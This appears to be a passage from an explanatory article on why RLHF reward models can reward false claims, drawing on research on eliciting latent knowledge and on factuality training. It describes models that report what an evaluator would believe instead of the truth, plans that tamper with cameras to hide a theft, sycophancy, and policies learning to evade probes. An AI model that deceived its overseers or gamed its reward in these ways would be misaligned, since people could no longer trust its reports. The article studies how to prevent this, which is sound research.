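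Many of the plans are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still look fine. But the predictor could hardly forecast that video correctly unless something in its calculations represented the swap or the tampering. That representation is its latent knowledge, and the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is to train the predictor to report it.

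The obvious method is to add a second output head, the reporter, which shares the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People label only the cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope that the reporter will also answer honestly in the harder ones.

Two different reporters would do perfectly in this training. The direct translator translates the predictor's model of the world into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point that holds the diamond and checks whether it lies inside the vault. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing only the actions and the predicted video. The two give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, so no number of correctly labelled examples can separate them. But if a theft is invisible on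 camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

If the labels contain mistakes, the training data actively favour the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes and the direct translator does not.

### What if the labeller knows more?

Christiano and colleagues consider getting the labels from someone better informed. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool another person who is watching, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, but the observer thinks to check only for flaws 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer gives the wrong answer, while the direct translator gives the right one.

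The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more thorough person who checks for all hundred flaws. This reporter matches the operator's label whenever the predictor has recognised the tampering, so the direct translator no longer has any advantage. Later the system finds an attack that uses a property of transistors no person understands, and the reporter answers that the diamond is safe.

In RLHF, the equivalent fix would be to pay labellers to look up birth years. That would greatly improve the labels, and may be all a developer needs for most biographies. But the reward model could still learn to predict what a diligent labeller would find, which is wrong if the labeller's source has the misprint.

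They also tried penalising reporters for complexity or computing time, because they expected simulating a person to take more work than looking up an answer that the predictor already has. They found counterexamples to these ideas too, but thought that a penalty on computing time might work with the right training data. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists even for the worst case.

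### The vault and the reward model

A reward model is built much like the reporter in eliciting latent knowledge, as a new head on a network that learned about the world by making predictions. The other parts correspond as follows.

| The vault | RLHF |
|---|---|
| Predictor, which learned to forecast video | Pretrained language model, which learned to predict text |
| Reporter, a new head that answers questions | Reward model's new head, which outputs a score |
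| Person who judges the video | Labeller who judges the response |
| Search for actions that look good | Training of the policy to score highly |
| Theft that the camera doesn't show | False birth year that labellers accept |
| Direct translator | Reward model that prefers 1887 because its network represents 1887 as correct |
| Human simulator | Reward model that prefers whichever draft the labeller would |

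The ranking loss measures only agreement with labellers, so a reward model that fits the labels perfectly reproduces the labellers' mistakes, even if it has all the policy's knowledge. Such a model is a human simulator, or an evaluation simulator if the labeller is an AI system. Extra knowledge can make it a better simulator. If labellers notice wrong dates for presidents but not for botanists, a well-informed reward model can learn to penalize the errors about presidents and ignore the ones about botanists. So a reward model may need the policy's knowledge to catch the policy's errors, but that knowledge isn't enough.

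Real reward models don't fit their labels perfectly, and sometimes that helps. In OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, large models avoided repeating some of the mistakes in their training labels, although this effect was weakest in reward modelling.

The two problems also differ in that ELK assumes the model knows the answer, while in the Llama 2 worry the policy may be guessing. Christiano and colleagues count a case against a method only if the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and knows that it is wrong. If the network has a stable belief that Marten was born in 1891, an honest reporter will report that year. If no model has learned when he was born, there is no year to elicit, but an honest reporter could at least report that the answer is a guess.

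The standard of success is different too. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails. They fear that methods that work on today's systems could fail soon after AI passes human ability, leaving too little time to find new ones. The conservative reward model that Kang and colleagues trained would easily fail this test. But it made the policy's biographies more accurate, so it would still be useful to a developer who wants fewer false biographies on average.

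### The impossibility theorems

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the argument about the two reporters mathematically. It describes training with causal influence diagrams, in which circles stand for facts about the world, squares for decisions and diamonds for rewards, and arrows show what influences what. A diagram for Marten would have a circle for her birth year, with arrows to the web pages that mention her. Those pages would influence both the policy's answer (a square) and the evaluator's verdict on the year (another circle). The reward would depend on whether the answer matched the verdict. No arrow would run directly from the birth year to the reward, because the developers can't observe the year.

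They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the agent's own best guess. Formally, the answer y to a question about Y is honest if, for every alternative ŷ,

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | o),

where o is what the agent observes and Pr_A is the probability according to the agent's own model of the world. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy is honest but not truthful on the rare occasions when the linesmen mislead him.

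This is a weaker kind of honesty than a reader of biographies would want. A policy that flatly states 1887 is honest even if it gives that year a probability of only 30%, as long as it considers every other year less likely. A perfectly honest agent, by this definition, could therefore still hallucinate by guessing. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that the definition would have to change if the question asked how confident the agent was.

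By Theorem 5.1, if an evaluator makes "learnable mistakes", every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. An evaluator makes a learnable mistake when, given the agent's information, the best guess about the truth differs from the best guess about the evaluator's verdict. An agent is robustly capable if it gives the highest-scoring answers across the training situations.

Suppose the policy is 90% sure of 1887, but thinks there is an 80% chance that the evaluator will settle on 1891, because the misprinted page is the easiest to find. An answer earns 1 if it matches the verdict and 0 otherwise, so 1891 earns 0.8 on average and 1887 at most 0.2. The highest-scoring answer is therefore one that the policy believes is false. Richens and Everitt had earlier proved that an agent this capable must have an accurate model of its environment, which rules out the explanation that the agent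 is itself mistaken.

Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the evaluator picks a wrong year one time in five, with no pattern, 1887 is still the best answer. The 2016 condition for informed oversight rules out learnable mistakes, which are errors in the reward that the agent can predict.

Theorem 5.2 deals with an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. An honest agent, which states the truth, and an evaluation simulator, which states what the evaluator believes, then earn the same reward on every training question. If the training method doesn't favour either, it may produce the simulator. This can happen without the overestimation during training that Lang and colleagues analysed. In RLHF, the problem can arise both when the reward model, trained on labelled comparisons, scores claims that no labeller has checked, and when the policy,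 trained on those scores, answers questions that never came up in training.

The result is more limited than the paper's title suggests. The theorem shows that the bad outcome is possible, but gives no estimate of how likely it is. It also follows almost directly from the assumption of indifference, since a method that might produce either agent can't guarantee the honest one. Gradient descent tends to find some solutions more easily than others, and if it strongly favoured honest agents, developers might do well without a guarantee. Christiano and colleagues thought it wasn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find.

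The theorem also doesn't cover methods that look inside the model, because they can distinguish two agents that behave identically. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback, and developers can also base rewards on a network's internal features.

Two other assumptions make the problem easier than it may be in practice. The first is that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables. This sets aside the difficulty that Christiano and colleagues focused on most, which is that the predictor may have no concept corresponding to "diamond". The second, made in Theorem 5.1, is that the agent's answer affects nothing except its reward. This holds for an evaluator who decides on the right year before reading the biography, but not for one who is persuaded by a confidently written biography.

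### Reading the answer from inside the network

Experiments suggest that models often retain an accessible record of the truth when they give false answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a particular kind of mistake when the name was Bob. For example, if asked with Bob's name in the prompt whether a city is the capital of its region, the model had to answer as if the capital were always the largest city. In addition problems, the first digit of Bob's answer was one too high. The team fine-tuned each of eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on 12 sets of questions, which produced 96 "quirky" models.

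The researchers then trained probes on the models' internal representations to distinguish true from false statements. In the hardest test, the probes learned only from Alice's easiest questions and had to judge Bob's hardest ones. This resembles ELK, where people can label only easy cases and the model's own answers can't be trusted. Alice's answers were all meant to be correct, so a probe could fit the training data by learning either what was true or what the model was about to say.

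Most probes learned something much closer to the truth. The best kind ranked a random true statement above a random false one 79% of the time, even though the model was giving Bob's wrong answers. A probe that followed Bob's answers would have scored 53%, and one trained and tested on Alice's questions 87%. The best probes therefore recovered about three-quarters of the difference. When the probes didn't also have to generalise from easy questions to hard ones, they recovered 89% of the difference.

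Probes on the middle layers tended to match the truth, while those on later layers sometimes matched the model's output. A reward model's head normally reads the last layer, so these results give one reason why its score might miss something that earlier layers represent, though fine-tuning can change what reaches the last layer.

Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that flags suspect answers without supplying the right ones. They recorded the normal pattern of probe outputs across all the layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs on each new question departed from it. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. The detector did worse on datasets where the models had barely learned Bob's mistakes, so it was probably not just responding to his name. A developer could use a similar detector to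 find which of a reward model's scores most need checking.

Probes that need no labels would be the most useful for ELK, but they did worse. One looks for a direction in the network along which a statement and its negation get opposite values. It recovered 54% of the difference when the researchers fitted it to Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they fitted it to all the questions, which is the intended use.

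The set-up is also more favorable to elicitation than RLHF. A quirky model has to keep the right answers available for Alice, whereas a reward model learns from one set of labels, with no equivalent of Alice. The researchers could also check the probes because they had the correct answers to every question. With questions that nobody can check, a developer would have to trust the probe. Researchers still use quirky models to test elicitation methods. *MechELK* (2026), for example, uses them among other benchmarks to evaluate its method on Llama 3 and Mistral.

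Another problem is that a probe trained on a model's right and wrong answers may learn to recognise whether the model knows the answer to a question, and be poor at telling a right answer from a wrong one. This can happen because, as *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of factual knowledge that models have but don't express, points out, a model usually knows the answers to the questions it gets right and usually doesn't know the answers to those it gets wrong. To avoid this, the researchers used only questions that the model normally answered correctly. They took that answer as the correct example, then sampled more randomly until the model produced a wrong answer to the same question.

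Either kind of probe would be useful for Marten's biography. A probe that detects whether the network has learned her birth year could discourage guesses. Choosing between 1887 and 1891 requires a probe that can compare two answers to the same question.

### Describing a better evaluator

If training produces a model that gives the answers its evaluator would judge correct, developers could try describing a better evaluator to it. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add a description of the evaluator to each training prompt. When they later use the model, they describe an ideal evaluator instead. They hope the model has enough latent knowledge of what such an evaluator would want.

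In their first experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on political answers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written from four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Each training prompt described the viewpoint of the answer. At test time, the prompt instead described an unbiased evaluator, which the model had never seen in training. The model treated the two sides of an issue consistently in 64.8% of 1,350 pairs of questions, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without the descriptions and 49.4% for one trained with the descriptions shuffled at random.

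Before any of this training, the model scored 82.0%, although it refused to answer more often. The descriptions therefore prevented about half of the damage from the biased data. Another Claude model graded the answers, and Harris and colleagues caution that it may have favoured text in the style of a related model.

Their second experiment is closer to RLHF. They used PPO to train Qwen2.5 7B Instruct to tell users whether their answers to one-digit addition problems were right. The model earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and s points for accepting one, where s varied from 0.5 to 1.5. The prompt stated the evaluator's "suggestibility" as a percentage that rose with s, from 33% to 100%. At test time, the prompt gave a suggestibility of 0%.

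| Training | Accepts wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled descriptions | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages combine two different results: in six of the nine training runs with correct descriptions, the model learned to respond strongly to them, and in the other three it stayed about as sycophantic as before.

The test is also easier than it looks. Rejecting a wrong answer brought a higher reward than accepting it whenever s was below 1, which was true in half of the training examples. The model had therefore already been trained with evaluators who rewarded the truth, and the description identified them. A suggestibility of 0% only continued this pattern. Without a description, accepting and rejecting a wrong answer brought the same reward on average, so training gave the other models little signal to improve.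 ELK, by contrast, is about questions on which no available evaluator reliably rewards the truth.

Harris and colleagues discuss two objections. The first is that a description of the evaluator may be wrong, and the model would then learn from the error. They reply that describing accurately how one gives feedback is easier than giving perfect feedback. The second is that the model may not treat an ideal evaluator as plausible, because it has only encountered real ones. They expect that it will to some extent, but say they are uncertain.

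They tested the method on policies, but a developer could also apply it to a reward model. Suppose labellers look up the birth year in only some comparisons and record when they do. A reward model that is given this record could learn that the draft with the right year always wins when the labeller has checked. The developer would then have it score every draft as if the labeller had checked. For Marten, it might use the year stored in its weights and score the draft with 1887 higher. But it might also predict what a labeller would find by searching for her, and score the draft with 1891 higher if the misprinted page comes up first.

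## What other ways are there to close the gap?

Besides starting the reward model from the policy's checkpoint, developers have tried to deal with the mismatch by giving the scorer evidence to read, computing the reward from knowledge a model already has, or using one model both to write the responses and to judge them.

### Giving the scorer evidence

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, trained a chatbot to answer questions about images. They started the reward model from the chatbot's supervised fine-tuned checkpoint, as the lineage argument recommends. That checkpoint was poor at relating text to images, and so was the reward model, which sometimes missed details that the chatbot had made up. They therefore gave the reward model additional text as input, either five captions of the image or, for some questions, three written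 explanations of the answer. They trained it on the same 10,000 human comparisons as before, which had cost $3,000 to collect.

Sun and colleagues tested the policies on 96 questions designed to provoke hallucinations. A 7-billion-parameter policy scored 1.8 before RLHF, and still 1.8 after training with an ordinary reward model of either 7 or 13 billion parameters. The policy scored 2.1 when the larger reward model also received captions as input. The larger ordinary reward model raised the policy's score on a test of general quality from 87.8 to 93.4, so its extra capacity evidently helped with something other than hallucination. The captions may not explain the whole gain, because Sun and colleagues also introduced penalties for long answers and for wrong answers to questions with a known answer.

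For biographies, the evidence has to come from a search. VeriScore, a fact-checking tool, splits a response into claims, searches the web for each one and has a language model decide whether the results support it. The original version took about two minutes per response, which is too slow for reinforcement learning. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel on 32 H100 processors. Their reward for a response with T claims, of which F have support, is

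r = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ · [1 if a judge prefers it to the original model's response, otherwise 0].

Training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with λ = 0 and μ = 0.1 raised the average share of supported claims across six benchmarks from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the number of supported claims per response from 23.5 to 29.0. On biographies, the share rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, so more than half of the claims still lacked support.

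The last term of the reward keeps the policy on topic. Asked who Leon Wildes was in an early experiment, the model identified him as an immigration attorney, then listed correct facts about immigration law. Without the last term, the share of supported claims reached 69.7%, but a GPT-4o judge preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's only 43.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% with the term.

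Adding a claim that has probability p of being supported raises the expected value of the first term, F/(T + 1), only if p is above the term's current value. In a biography with 5 supported claims out of 10, the term is 5/11, or 0.45, so adding a birth year with a 50% chance of being right raises its expected value. In a biography with 9 supported claims out of 10, the term is 0.82, and the same guess lowers it. Guessing is therefore most likely to raise the term in biographies of people the policy knows little about, such as Elsa Marten.

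*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* avoids this problem by giving a response 1 point if the scorer finds no error and 0 otherwise, so an uncertain claim can only lower the expected reward. But adding a true claim doesn't raise the reward. In the earlier example, the policy omits Marten's birth year in 50% of drafts, correctly writes 1887 in 20% and gives a wrong year in 30%. If the scorer catches every wrong year, intensive training removes the wrong years and keeps the other two outcomes in their original ratio of 5 to 2, so the policy omits the year in 71% of drafts and gives the correct one in 29%.

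Only the KL penalty keeps the answers detailed. When it was too weak, the policy learned to write short, uninformative answers. With a suitable penalty, the average biography by Qwen3 8B shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The average share of false claims on two long-form tests fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. Training instead with a reward for overall quality, as judged by a language model, raised that share to 65.4%.

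The training taught the policy which claims to leave out, but it taught few or no new facts. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the policy declined to answer 55% of the time when it had the option. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training.

The two scorers also treat missing evidence differently. VeriScore counts a claim as unsupported unless the search results support it, while the binary scorer accepts a claim unless the documents contradict it. If the results don't mention Marten's birth year, VeriScore rejects both 1887 and 1891, and the binary scorer accepts both. In the quiz's terms, VeriScore sets q to 0 for claims it can't check, and the binary scorer sets it to 1. The binary scorer's developers also dropped prompts for which they found fewer than three documents, so someone as obscure as Marten might never come up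 in training.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) measured how harsh VeriScore is. Two of them checked 300 claims by hand. On the claims where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it had accepted, but only 65% of those it had rejected.

They also retrained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with five published methods, including Chen and colleagues' method but not the binary reward, and compared the results on the same tests. No method substantially improved on the original model. However, their version of Chen and colleagues' method used a tenth of the original training steps and updated only a small set of added weights, so the result doesn't show that the full method fails.

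When they checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for the methods that wrote at length, and the ranking of the methods changed. A policy's measured accuracy can therefore depend heavily on which source the checker uses.

One of the five methods, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the policy has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. When Amatya and colleagues used the published learning rate, or skipped an initial round of supervised training, the policy collapsed into refusing to answer.

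A model that reasons before answering may make a false statement in its reasoning. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) had a language model compare each sentence of the reasoning with supplied evidence. A sentence scores 1 if the evidence implies it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. Training can then encourage one sentence and discourage another in the same response.

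Li and Ng argue that this helps a policy that always gives the same wrong answer, because a reward based only on final answers would always be zero and give the policy nothing to learn from. But their method compares each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same prompt. If every response states that Marten was born in 1891 and earns the same total reward, the policy still gets no signal.

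A scorer can also choose its own searches. *EAVer* (2026) describes a verifier trained to group related claims, adapt its searches to them and reuse evidence it has already found. Used as a reward model, it might find Marten's birth record where a fixed query would miss it, though it could need several searches to produce a single score.

Searching costs much less than human checking, for which Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of $4 per long response. But reinforcement learning needs millions of scores. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search as the scorer for 300 training steps. The search fee alone would be 3.5 cents per score, or $344,064 for about 9.8 million scores.

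### Rewarding what the model already knows

Developers can avoid searching during training by using the model's own confidence as the reward, but this only brings out what the model has already learned. Suppose a well-calibrated model answers many two-option questions and gives one option a 60% probability each time, so that its favoured option is right on 60% of them. If it picks answers at random according to these probabilities, it is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Rewarding the option to which it gives the higher probability can raise this to 60% at most, and the model will then be wrong every time on the other 40% of questions.

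In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian and colleagues applied this idea to long answers, including biographies. They split each draft into claims and turned each claim into a question, such as when Marten was born. The model answered each question many times, and they treated more consistent answers as a sign of higher confidence. They then trained the model to prefer drafts with higher average confidence. This produced more accurate 7-billion-parameter models without human labels or reference texts. The method favours a draft that omits Marten's birth year if the model gives a different year each time, but it favours a draft with the wrong year if the model consistently gives 1891 because of a misprint.

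FAITH, another method that Amatya and colleagues retrained, also samples repeatedly to estimate whether the model knows an answer. It writes the estimate into the prompt and adjusts the reward to match. The policy they trained answered in a word or a sentence, even when asked for a biography. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell from 41.6% to 17.0%. These problems may come from the very short answers used in supervised training and a reward that accepted fragments of the reference answers, rather than from the confidence estimates.

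Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a way to test what a model knows before teaching it when to answer. Meta took passages from the pretraining data and had Llama 3 write a factual question about each. Llama 3 then answered each question several times and graded its answers against the passage. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal to use as a training example. The passage supplies the fact the grader needs, but if it comes from the page with the misprint, the grader will mark 1891 as correct. Meta also collected some labelled data on sensitive topics where false statements are common.

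*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also avoids searching during training. It bases the reward on verified facts that the original model already expresses, using a checklist prepared in advance and a reward model for truthfulness.

A model can also supply the labels for training a reward model. Wen and colleagues tried this in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). They searched for a set of labels with few logical contradictions, in which the model could predict each label from the others. A reward model trained on these labels outperformed one trained on human labels, and the assistant trained with it outperformed the assistant trained with the human-label reward model. However, consistent labels can still be false. If the most prominent pattern in the model is what a typical labeller would approve, this method could produce an evaluation simulator.

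### Reading the reward from a frozen network

Prasad and colleagues based the reward on a model's internal representations. Their policy started as Gemma 3 12B, a chat model from Google, and they trained probes to read the original Gemma's representations. The pipeline has five steps:

1. Gemma wrote about 84,000 long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted about 65 checkable claims from each and verified them with web search. Of about 5 million claims, it labelled 65% as supported and 23% as unsupported, and left the rest undecided.
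2. One probe learned from these labels to find claims in a text, and another learned to predict whether a claim was false.
3. If the second probe gave a claim at least a 70% probability of being false, the policy had to reconsider it in a separate prompt. It could maintain, retract or correct the claim, and it wrote a short passage to do so.
4. Two more probes scored that passage. One had learned to recognise successful corrections and the other to recognise proper retractions, from about 660,000 examples graded by Gemini. The original Gemma also checked whether the passage was readable and specific.
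5. Reinforcement learning compared 32 passages about the same claim and favoured those with higher rewards. Retractions earned less than equally convincing corrections, because they are easier to write.

During training, the reward probes read the representations that the original, frozen Gemma forms when it processes the policy's text. If they read the policy's own representations, training could raise the score by changing those representations while the text stayed false. With a frozen network, the same text always gets the same score, so the policy has to change what it writes to raise its score. Training against a detector can still teach a model to evade it, here by finding false wording that the probes score as true. Prasad and colleagues concluded that their safeguards had worked over 360 training steps, but said further training might change this.

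The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%:

- 10 percentage points came from the trained policy making fewer false claims in the first place.
- 13 points came from retractions and corrections of false claims.
- 35 points came from leaving those retractions and corrections in the answer, which made the policy more accurate in the rest of the text.

Most of the benefit therefore requires running the probes whenever the model is used. The 58% figure also involves choosing among 32 passages for each flagged claim. With the same probes and a single passage per claim, left in the text, the original Gemma got a reduction of about 31%. Without these insertions, the trained policy's answers averaged 63.4 claims, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't improve by saying less.

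The probes caught 56% of the trained policy's false claims. The policy corrected 22% of those, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%. The probes also wrongly flagged about one true claim per answer. The original Gemma maintained between 29% and 44% of these true claims, depending on the run, but the trained policy maintained almost none because maintaining a flagged claim always earned zero reward. In one answer, the policy denied knowing of a real court case, *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, then kept discussing the case and retracting what it wrote.

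The probes were better at identifying good passages than Gemma was when asked directly. In one test, the original Gemma wrote 256 passages for each flagged claim, and either the probes or Gemma's own 1-to-10 ratings determined which one to use. The success rate was nearly 15 percentage points higher with the probes. The network evidently contained information about the quality of its corrections that its ratings didn't reflect.

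Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost $3,818, or about 0.04 cents per score, roughly a ninetieth of Gemini's search fee. This excludes the cost of training the probes. Labelling the claims and passages took about 1.7 million requests with web search, which would cost around $60,000 at the same price. With that included, the method is about five times cheaper than search for a single training run, and developers would save more by reusing the probes.

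The probes learned from Gemini's labels to distinguish true claims from false ones using Gemma's internal representations, but they can't supply a fact that Gemma never learned. If Marten's birth year isn't in Gemma's weights, the probes might detect that 1891 is a guess and reward a retraction, but they would have little basis for preferring 1887. If Gemma stably represents the year as 1891, the probes may well classify that claim as true.

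In *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026) used a simpler internal signal, the size of the outputs of selected attention heads (the parts of a network that combine information from different tokens). They trained a small network on true and false answers from TruthfulQA to turn these measurements into a risk score. They then trained the policy with PPO, penalising answers with a high score. Like Prasad and colleagues, they kept the scorer frozen. They also froze the policy's underlying model and trained only small sets of added weights.

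In tests on questions with supplied documents, the method produced a smaller share of answers with unsupported claims than the strongest competing system. The difference was 3.3 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the underlying model. The reward also compared each answer with a reference answer, so it did not rely on the internal signal alone.

### Using one model for both roles

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model. It starts from the exact solution to the RLHF objective, which gives the best policy for any reward. Solving for the reward instead gives

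r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + c(x),

where c(x) depends only on the prompt. The policy therefore defines an implicit reward: a response scores highly if training has made it more likely. When two responses to the same prompt are compared, c(x) cancels out, and the ranking loss becomes

loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] ).

Minimising this loss trains the policy directly on the comparisons. The policy and reward model can't have different knowledge, because they are the same network. But before training, π equals π_ref, so the implicit reward doesn't distinguish between responses, even if the model can identify the false ones. The model learns what to prefer from the comparisons, so if a labeller chooses the draft that says 1891, DPO makes that draft more likely relative to the one that says 1887, even if the model has the correct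 year in its weights.

DPO can therefore work well if whoever or whatever ranks the responses can recognise the truth. When Chen and colleagues used VeriScore to choose the preferred responses, DPO raised the average share of supported claims to 67.8%, almost the same as with reinforcement learning. But the judge preferred the DPO model's responses to the original model's only 37.8% of the time. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* found a larger difference in accuracy between DPO and reinforcement learning. With feedback from VeriScore, DPO reduced the average share of false claims from 61.9% to 53.4%, while reinforcement learning reduced it to 40.6%.

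In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues had one model write several responses and grade them. They trained the model on its own preferences with DPO, then repeated the process with the updated model. One model's grading errors overlap with its writing errors even more than the errors of two related models would, so this training will tend to reinforce what the model already gets wrong.

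DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a way to improve a generator and a verifier together. The team trained the verifier on mathematical proofs that experts had graded, then used it to reward the generator. The generator also had to assess its own proofs and received a higher reward for accurate assessments, so reporting real flaws increased its reward. As the generator improved, its proofs became harder to check. The team ran the verifier many times on these proofs to produce new labels, then used the labels to train the verifier further.

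Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) has the model judge its own responses to open-ended requests. To keep these judgements reliable, the developers also train the judge on tasks whose answers they can check automatically.

Both systems depend on information beyond the agreement between writer and judge, such as expert grades or automatic checks. Mathematics also suits this approach because a proof contains what a verifier needs to check it. More computation can therefore reveal an error the model first missed, though it can't supply a birth year the model never learned. The writer and judge can agree because they share knowledge, ignorance or a mistaken belief, so agreement alone doesn't show that an answer is true.

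The table applies the three approaches to the four cases from the beginning, using Marten's birth year as the example.

| Who knows the year? | Evidence for the scorer | Reward from a model's own knowledge | One model in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy knows, but the reward model does not | Helps if the evidence includes the year | Helps if the reward comes from the policy's starting model and that model knows the year | Removes the mismatch, but training must still reward the right year |
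| The reward model knows, but the policy does not | Already covered: the score can discourage errors and reinforce 1887 if the policy writes it | Does not arise if both use the same starting model | Does not arise |
| Neither knows | Helps if a search finds the year | Can discourage guessing, but cannot supply the year | Can discourage guessing if training rewards admitting doubt, but cannot supply the year |
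| Both know, but the labeller does not | Helps if reliable evidence replaces or corrects the labeller's judgement | Helps if the signal tracks truth rather than likely approval | DPO still learns the labeller's choices; a model that judges itself may use what it knows |
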